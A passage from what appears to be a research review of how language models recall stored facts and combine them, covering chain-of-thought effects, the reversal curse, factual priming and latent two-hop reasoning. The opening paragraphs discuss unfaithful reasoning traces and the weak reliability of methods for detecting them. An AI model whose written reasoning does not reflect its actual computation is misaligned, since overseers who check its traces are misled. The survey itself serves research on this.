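On mathematical and multi-step questions, higher unfaithfulness consistently went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but its relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent. Checking whether the answer is right therefore can't replace checking the trace. The unfaithfulness measure covers only dependence on earlier steps. Because a hint in the question is already part of the question, the measure would not count its influence on the answer as unfaithful.

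Methods for judging individual traces are also still unreliable. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on five sets of traces labelled faithful or unfaithful. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. On traces from a Qwen3 model, a language model acting as judge averaged 57.5%, and a test based on cutting the trace averaged 60.7%. The paper's own method, which tracks how the network's internal state changes across layers and over the course of the trace, reached 74.9%.

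## Recalling a stored fact

A language model can get a factual question wrong for two reasons. Its weights may not contain the fact, in which case no prompt or chain of thought can bring it out, or they may contain the fact but the question fails to bring it out. For example, if someone asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a music club in Manchester, and the model names the wrong band, the error doesn't show whether the model never learned that it was Oasis or learned it but couldn't produce it.

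Writing more text before the answer helps models recall many stored facts. It isn't obvious why it should, because recalling a fact takes a single step, with no calculation or plan to carry out.

### A fact the model holds but cannot produce

In the clearest demonstration, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small language model with 410 million weights on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy trained on 1,000 capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same capitals written as statements and in four other forms, including a question and a dialogue. In the second stage, both copies trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

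Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a format neither had seen in training, the first copy scored 0% and the second 97.7%. Both had learned the new capitals from the same text, so the difference must come from what the second copy had learned earlier about producing a capital on request. Earlier training that gave every country the wrong capital also helped, so the benefit didn't depend on learning true facts.

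Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals left its score at 0%. Rewording the request to end in "is" raised the score to 94.8%. The weights did not change, so a new prompt can almost entirely fix a complete failure without teaching the model anything.

### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference in large models, using real facts. They tested 13 models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The weights of most commercial models are secret, so they defined storage and recall by how a model answers. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

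- A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of two tests. Both supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one test the model continues the text, and in the other a question replaces the last, unfinished sentence.
- A fact is *known* if the model passes all four questions that come without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the item that comes later in the article, and two reverse questions ask for the item that comes first. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.

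For the Oasis fact, a direct question is where the band played its first gig, and a reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The models took the encoding tests without a chain of thought, so they could not work out the answer in writing. They answered the four questions both with and without one. The results place each fact in one of five profiles, and the table shows how common each profile was in four of the models.

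| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 31.6% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with a chain of thought | 8.6% | 10.3% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without a chain of thought | 36.2% | 65.7% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
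| Inference without encoding | No | Only with a chain of thought | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts. Without a chain of thought, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite encoding them. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalls 64% of these facts and Gemini 3 Pro recalls 58%, while the other models trained to reason recall between 40 and 65% of theirs. Models recover fewer than 20% of the facts they don't encode this way.

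Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily recall a larger share of what they store. From the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to the one with 27 billion, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while the share of facts that were encoded but not directly recalled rose to about 40%.

GPT-4.1 gives some idea of what prompting alone can do, because it is not a reasoning model and wrote a chain of thought only when prompted. It encodes about as many facts as GPT-5 and directly recalls slightly more of them. But its chain of thought recovered 34% of the encoded facts it could not recall directly, about half GPT-5's rate. The two models differ in more than their training to reason, so the comparison is only suggestive. Chain-of-thought prompting made the larger Gemma models more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. It seems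 to have made their guesses more varied without making recall more reliable.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions, so some facts will inevitably count as encoded but not known. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% as known. About a third of the facts would therefore count as encoded but not known, even though all the questions were equally hard.

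Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast deliberately, arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. In their results, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It must therefore have passed at least one of the pairs for 82.9 + 74 − 65 ≈ 92%. If success in one direction were enough, only about 8% of encoded facts would count as not recalled, instead of about 35%. In most of its recall failures, then, GPT-5 answered both questions correctly in one direction but missed at least one in the other.

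The pass mark matters less. The strongest models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues required 99% of the answers to be right.

The encoding tests may have a weakness too, because a model might infer the answer from the passage. In one item, the passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with a bassist, and the model has to supply the bassist's name, which is hard to guess. The program that selected the facts had instructions to reject easy answers, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. But the same instructions describe "tennis player" as an excellent item after the words "Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional", and a model could guess that. Later checks removed almost two-thirds of the candidates.

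The smallest Gemma model passed an encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal most of the answers. But larger models are also better at inference, so they may work out answers that the smallest model couldn't. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that models can complete without having trained on that exact text, including a predictable sequence of weekdays and dates.

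Of the facts classed as encoded, GPT-5 could produce about 92% in at least one direction without the passage. The passage is needed as evidence that the model stores the other 8%. The definitions therefore exaggerate how much GPT-5 cannot recall, but the estimate of how much it stores looks sound.

### Reversed questions and rare facts

Models often do worse on reverse questions, an effect that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to produce A when asked about B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't say who Bob's wife is. A model with 1 billion weights almost never answered such questions correctly after training on facts in one direction. Changing the training data raised its success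 rate to 50%.

"A is B" is shorthand, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid question. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so a question that asks for one of them has to add a detail such as the director's name.

The order of the training text seems to be the main cause of reversal failures. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), the failures largely disappeared when the model saw facts in both orders, and they did not come from misunderstanding inverse relations such as husband and wife. Ordinary text mentions many facts in both orders, which probably explains why the gap for GPT-5 is only 9 percentage points. An experiment, by contrast, can ensure that a model sees only one order.

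When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a model that had stored only the direction it learned, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, would also pass, because it could start from Oasis when Oasis was among the options. The result is still good evidence that the fact is in the weights and that the model doesn't recall it when the question is open-ended.

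A chain of thought may help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidate bands and check each one in the familiar direction. That would fit the results for GPT-5, which gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, however, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to the model's failure to store the facts.

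The model could also produce this pattern by guessing correctly from the passage, since a rare fact it guessed would look like one it had stored but couldn't recall. But without the passage, a chain of thought raised recall of the rare facts by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for the popular ones, so Gemini 3 Pro could evidently produce many of the rare facts without seeing the passage.

### Looking for knowledge inside the network

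When the weights are public, researchers can look for stored facts more directly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and a method that ranks five of them correctly scores 5/6, or 0.83.

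They compared two kinds of scores. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, including the probability that it will label a proposed answer "true". Internal scores come from a probe, a classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores rank answers better than any external scores.

On about 1,700 questions, three models with 7 to 9 billion weights all had hidden knowledge. The internal measure was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

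This is also a form of recognition, because the classifier receives the answer and only has to judge it. The classifier also trained on about 2,000 similar questions, so it may have picked up general signs of a plausible answer. But the result suggests that sampling more answers will miss some of what a model stores.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Thinking to Recall*, whether a chain of thought helps a model recall such facts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the weights were the same in both cases. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed templates, such as asking who wrote a given book.

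The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, so reasoning must have helped with some answers that were very unlikely without it.

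Reasoning doesn't seem to help mainly by breaking questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The others showed no sign of gaining more from reasoning, but there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with a dummy trace, the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." did worse than the long trace, so switching to reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain. As with filler tokens in arithmetic, the network apparently uses the extra positions to compute.

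On SimpleQA-Verified, longer dummy traces helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but performance declined at 4,000 tokens and beyond. No length of dummy trace matched real reasoning across the range of pass@k, though the difference was small for a single attempt. Elsewhere, the paper reports average accuracy with ordinary reasoning of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable, meaningless text provided at least three-quarters of the gain from reasoning.

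### Related facts, true and invented

The real traces rarely contained a logical derivation. They listed possible answers, described searches the model could not run, and mentioned facts related to the question. To see whether these facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from each trace and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably better when given the remaining list than when given meaningless text of similar length, even with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts in place of the trace worked as well as full reasoning.

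This effect is called factual priming. In one case, a model with reasoning off was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal and answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, its trace listed the kings in order. When it received the first nine kings as context, it correctly named Birendra with reasoning still off. When it received dummy text instead, it named the seventh king.

Listing the first nine kings may help partly by ruling out nine wrong answers. But listing related facts can also make a stored name easier to produce, much as singing one line of a song can help a person remember the next. The Wikipedia passages in Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests probably work similarly, which would explain how a model can complete a passage but fail to answer a short question about the same fact.

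The model writes these related facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to web search and had it check every fact in its own traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

A difficult question can cause both invented facts and a wrong answer, so these differences exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore also compared traces for the same question, plotting the success rate with invented facts against the rate without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers interpret as evidence of harm because they are below 1. But some of the rates came from as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis would lower the slope even if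 invented facts did no harm.

Selecting traces gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Using only traces that stated some facts raised expected accuracy to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Using only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3% and 59.8%. Avoiding invented facts therefore added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that much of the larger difference between the two groups of traces reflects how hard the questions were.

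### Training a model to search its memory

Reasoning models learn to write their traces mainly from problems in mathematics and programming, where the useful steps differ from those that help with recalling a fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four such models recall facts less well by default than they could. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised their accuracy on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The gain was small, but the same phrase lowered the accuracy of three of the models on mathematics, where they presumably already reasoned well.

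Training had a much larger effect. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning similar to DeepSeek's to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, but on SimpleQA it barely changed. The share of trivia answers that exactly matched the reference rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, so the model also learned how to phrase its answers.

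The new traces were slightly longer but not visibly better. Often the correct answer just appeared earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right text for recalling a fact is whatever helps the model recall it, whether or not the text makes sense to a reader.

A model can even learn to recall facts better without writing a trace. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions immediately, then tested them on facts that had not appeared in the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions. Chain-of-thought prompting helped the original models less, and inconsistently. Before training, the models could usually produce the newly recalled answers within 256 attempts, so the training seems to have made stored answers more probable. It brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models rarely answered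 correctly to begin with.

A prompt can sometimes supply a good search method. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical codes stand for, such as 57.95 (replacement of a urinary catheter). One prompt told the models to work down the hierarchy from chapter to range to individual code. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 54.1% to 71.7%, close to the 77.8% that DeepSeek-R1 reached without such instructions. But the questions were multiple-choice, so a model could also use what it knew about neighbouring codes to rule out wrong options.

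In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on questions it could not answer, about obscure facts it had probably never seen. They then tested it on common facts that it had previously failed to recall, which involved different kinds of relations from those in the training questions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on these facts from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary training on the correct answers raised it to only 1%. The training questions did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have already stored the ones it recalled.

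### What more reasoning cannot supply

Once a model is already reasoning, more reasoning does little to improve its accuracy on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned about such questions and found no consistent improvement in accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many tokens but was almost equally accurate. This is compatible with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that turning reasoning on can help.

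Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers, mainly because models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had not attempted when it reasoned less. In one trace, it made up supporting details as it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that reasoning cannot go beyond the information in the weights. Let *A* be the correct answer, *W* the trained model, *T* the text it generates and *R* its final response. For a given question,

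I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *W*),

where I(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The model produces its text from the question and its weights, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The text therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do.

A chain of thought can help a model recall facts it has stored, but it adds no new information about the world. For example, if a stranger's birthday never appeared in the training data and can't be inferred from it, and all 365 dates are equally likely, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether it writes ten tokens or ten thousand. If the date is in the weights but the question doesn't bring it out, the theorem allows a chain of thought to help. A chain of thought can also combine stored facts into a conclusion that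 no training text stated, though this would account for less than 1% of the Wikipedia facts for the models in the table.

A model has to get new facts from an outside source. On a set of questions about hard-to-find information, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could use a search tool. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens didn't change its accuracy, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose by more than 10 percentage points.

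## Combining stored facts without writing the steps

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail to answer a question that needs both, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two lookups. The item that links the two facts is called the bridge entity. Here it is the number 86, which does not appear in the question.

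If the model is allowed to write steps, it can write that Tesla died at 86, and then it only has to name element 86. If it has to answer at once, it must find 86 and use it to find radon within a single forward pass, which is a form of latent reasoning. A model that stores only Tesla's birth and death dates, July 1856 and January 1943, must also calculate his age by subtracting the years and then taking off one, because he died before his birthday that year. If it skips that correction, it gets 87 and answers francium.

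Small models often fail to combine even very familiar facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. The models correctly answered 119 of 120 questions that needed one fact, but only 35 of 60 that needed two. When they failed, they typically stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

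*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured this failure in larger models. Its measure, the compositionality gap, is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong when it can answer each step correctly on its own. Across four tasks, two of them factual, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, with no improvement after 70 billion.

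### The proposed route through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity inside six models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They took the numbers a model had computed at the word "Imagine" after a given layer and inserted them into an unrelated prompt, which led the model to describe what they represented. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the bridge entity was present at that layer.

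They proposed that the model works in this order:

1. The lower layers find Lennon while processing "Imagine".
2. Attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. The upper layers use it to find Yoko Ono.

In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17. This order shows how a model could store both facts and still fail to combine them. If the bridge, Lennon, first appears at layer 20 but the fact about his wife is stored only in layer 10, the forward pass can't go back to retrieve it.

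To test this, Biran and colleagues copied numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. In up to 66% of failures, at least one choice of layers gave the right answer. Because this takes the best result over many choices, it shows what the model could have done but doesn't offer a practical repair. The timing evidence is mixed, since the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two.

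*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) searches for the attention components responsible for the second stage by selecting those that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but not when the prompt supplies it. In one test, activations from a Korean question about the capital of Rod Laver's country made the model write "Australia" in English.

### Evidence against a tidy order

In *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the final answer sometimes became readable before the bridge that should lead to it. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the answer first appeared around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge between layers 5 and 6. The expected order held on two-hop questions. It also held in the unfiltered averages for four-hop questions in GPT-J, an older model, though GPT-J answered only 42 of those questions correctly.

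Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many possibly relevant items early, including likely answers, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. An answer could appear early because the question's wording suggests it, even if the model hasn't worked through the chain. The lookups may therefore overlap, and doing them in sequence may be only the most common pattern.

Models sometimes answer correctly with no sign of the intermediate fact. When Khandelwal and Pavlick asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director inside the model before the year appeared. When they asked for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym clearly appeared first. The model seems to answer some questions directly.

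Finding the bridge inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, either. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. When the model had only memorized its training data and could answer almost no new combinations, they could already read the correct bridge from it in 92% of cases.

### Why invented facts rule out shortcuts

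Many texts mention Yoko Ono together with *Imagine*, so a model could get the right answer by connecting the two directly, without two-hop reasoning through the fact that Lennon performed the song.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No pretraining text connects Russ with Showing, so a model that can reliably say where Russ's spouse was born must have combined the two facts.

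They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the combined question, answered both directly and in steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs.

The models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write steps, but they stayed at chance without them. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure assigned the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

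The order of the layers can't explain a failure this complete. If the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy without written steps did not improve.

Llama 3 8B did combine some pairs of invented facts when both facts appeared in the same training document, although it may have learned to associate Russ with Showing directly. It also succeeded in some cases when both facts were in the prompt and it didn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

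The strongest positive result came from pairs in which only the first fact was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator without naming the language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it could have answered about 64% of the combined questions if it had always combined the facts correctly. Without writing steps, it answered about 20%, nearly a third of that maximum. No shortcut could connect a fictional person with Scala's real creator, so the result shows that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, although this one did so unreliably.

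### Shortcut controls for real facts

Real facts are harder to control, because a model may have seen the start and end of the chain together in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could give that answer without using the bridge, because many texts mention Johansson together with the country.

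Yang and colleagues took several steps to exclude such questions:

- They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its starting item and its answer never appeared in the same document. As a further check, they used Google Search.
- They removed questions whose wording gives the bridge away, such as those that ask about the country of the University of Washington.
- They asked each question again with the starting item missing, as in "In the year the person was born". If the model still gave the right answer, they did not count the question for that model.
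- They discarded responses in which the model wrote the bridge or listed several possible answers.

The document search and the removal of questions with giveaway wording left 7,232 questions. The other two checks then excluded some of these separately for each model. Among the remaining questions where GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 92.8% correctly with a chain of thought and 7.6% without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% correctly without one. On a similar set built without these controls, scores for latent reasoning were about three times as high.

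Accuracy without steps varied widely with the kind of bridge. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5% of questions when the bridge was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only about 2% have a country, so the low averages mostly reflect questions with year bridges. Chain-of-thought accuracy varied much less. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about countries together or in combination.

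They also examined OLMo 7B, whose training data are public, so they could confirm that it had never seen the starting item and the answer in the same training sequence. During training, the model came to know both facts for 110 questions and answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before the combination.

### Newer models

More recent models can sometimes answer three-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues cite results by Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of three-hop questions without a chain of thought, and 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer. Those tokens contain neither of the two bridges, so the model can't read the intermediate answers from them.

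In their own tests, Brauer and colleagues described a place or element, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, and asked for the last letter of its name. DeepSeek V3 answered 61% correctly without filler and 70% with it, and Kimi K2 answered 69% and 75%. These questions may be easier because the second step is spelling rather than recalling another fact. Adding the atomic numbers of two elements was harder, even though neither lookup depends on the other. DeepSeek V3 answered 21% correctly without filler and 24% with it, and Kimi K2 answered 27% and 36%.

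Having billions of weights doesn't guarantee that a model can do even the simplest combination of facts without writing the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably did better. The facts were in the prompt, so a failure to store them can't explain the result. Llama 3 8B, which is the same size, combined some facts from the prompt in Balesni and colleagues' test, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can do this.

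### Exposure to combinations

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) investigated what a model has to see in pretraining before it can combine facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. The friend is the bridge between Zinedine and the birthday in a question such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

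The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group. The training text gave single facts about everyone but combined facts only about the exposed group. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so no combined fact involved anyone in the held-out group. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the rest and on the held-out group. The table shows accuracy without written steps for the smallest model, which has 124 million weights. The structured records in the first and last rows state the facts as bare triples of subject, relation and object.

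| Extra training text | Exposed, one fact | Exposed, two facts | Held out, one fact | Held out, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as structured records | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Combinations that name the friend or enemy | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Combinations that leave out the name | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds of combination | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and structured records | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

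In the first row, the models recall 97% of the single facts but can combine almost none of them. Adding text that names the bridge does not help by itself, presumably because it gives the model no practice at finding the bridge when the name is missing. Adding combinations that leave out the name helps a lot, but only for the people who appear in them. For the held-out group, none of the nine kinds of extra text raised two-fact accuracy above about 2%.

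Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 to 2% even for the exposed group. The models had therefore not learned a general method that they could apply to one more step, and Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to particular people. Larger models, with up to 774 million weights, showed the same gap when trained on single facts alone. Even these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary long texts, where related facts often appear close together, might supply some of the missing exposure.

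### What the upper layers learn

Ye and colleagues report that their models could combine two facts if the first had appeared only on its own in training, but not if the second had. When the researchers removed a fact from the second position in every training combination, the model failed on new questions that needed it there, even though it still used that fact in the first position.

This may explain a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Their models failed to combine two facts when both were invented, but sometimes succeeded when only the first was. In that case, the second fact came from pretraining, where it had probably appeared in combination with many other facts.

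Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the difference to the model's layers. They trained small eight-layer transformers on 40,000 invented facts and many combinations of them, but kept 5% of the facts out of every combination. Suppose "Hay was born in Showing" is one of the facts kept out. When the model learns it as a single fact, the lower layers retrieve Showing from the word "Hay", and the upper layers only pass the answer on. But the question about Russ's spouse doesn't contain the word "Hay". The lower layers work out Hay from Russ, and the upper layers then have to get from Hay to Showing, which they have never learned to do.

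Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the missing single facts, using the network's internal numbers as input instead of text. The model then did substantially better on the combinations it had been failing, although the extra training included none of them.

In the second, they changed the network so that information passes through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the layers that store Hay's birthplace receive Hay as input. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on combinations whose second fact had appeared only on its own, and to 84% on those where neither fact had appeared in a combination. On natural-language questions based on Wikidata, the looped network scored 79% and 66% on the same two kinds of combination.

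Changing the training data can also fix the fault in an ordinary network. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed their model each individual fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the position of the second fact in a combined question. The model eventually answered all the questions combining facts it had seen only individually. This worked only when the training data still included combinations of other facts, and those facts were also shown in the new format. The result qualifies the conclusion of Karmim and colleagues, because a fact need not appear in a combination if training links it to others that do. However, the experiment used only 200 invented entities, so it doesn't show that the method would work on ordinary text.

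### What writing the bridge adds

A written bridge has much the same effect as the second pass in a looped network. Once the model has written "86", it can use the fact that element 86 is radon as it learned it. It no longer matters which layers store the fact or whether it ever appeared as the second step in training. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this by measuring how much models of different sizes can memorize. Models seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if they can write the steps.

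Writing out the steps helps more when a question requires combining more facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions with two, three and four hops without writing the steps. As the number of hops increased, the training data required grew exponentially and the number of layers required grew linearly. With a chain of thought, each extra hop takes only one more written step, provided the model knows the fact.

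The experiment with Russ and Hay is therefore clear evidence that written steps can extend what a model is able to answer. With the same weights, the model answered at chance level without steps and mostly correctly with them. The question contained neither fact, so the model can't have learned them from the prompt, and a shortcut can't have supplied the answer. The model could already look up each fact, but it couldn't use the result of one lookup as the input to the other without writing the name.

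The models in that experiment had practised answering such questions in steps during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that a prompt alone would have been enough. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o without any further training, and its score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when prompted to write out the steps. The trace is informative on questions like these, as with METR's difficult clues, because the model usually has to write the bridge to reach the answer.

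Reasoning models still fail to combine some facts they know. With up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, OpenAI's o4-mini had a compositionality gap of 18% on Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

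## How to tell a recall failure from a reasoning failure

Anya Briar Forger is an invented person, born on October 2, 1996. A model that read her biography in training may still answer "no" to the question "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" There are four possible causes:

- The weights don't contain her birth date.
- The weights contain the date, but the question doesn't bring it out.
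- The model can recall the date and can tell that October is an even month, but it doesn't combine the two steps.
- The model doesn't know how to tell whether a month is even.

An accuracy score can't separate these causes, because they all produce the same wrong answer. Changing the question in different ways can reveal them, though each test can also mislead.

### Four tests

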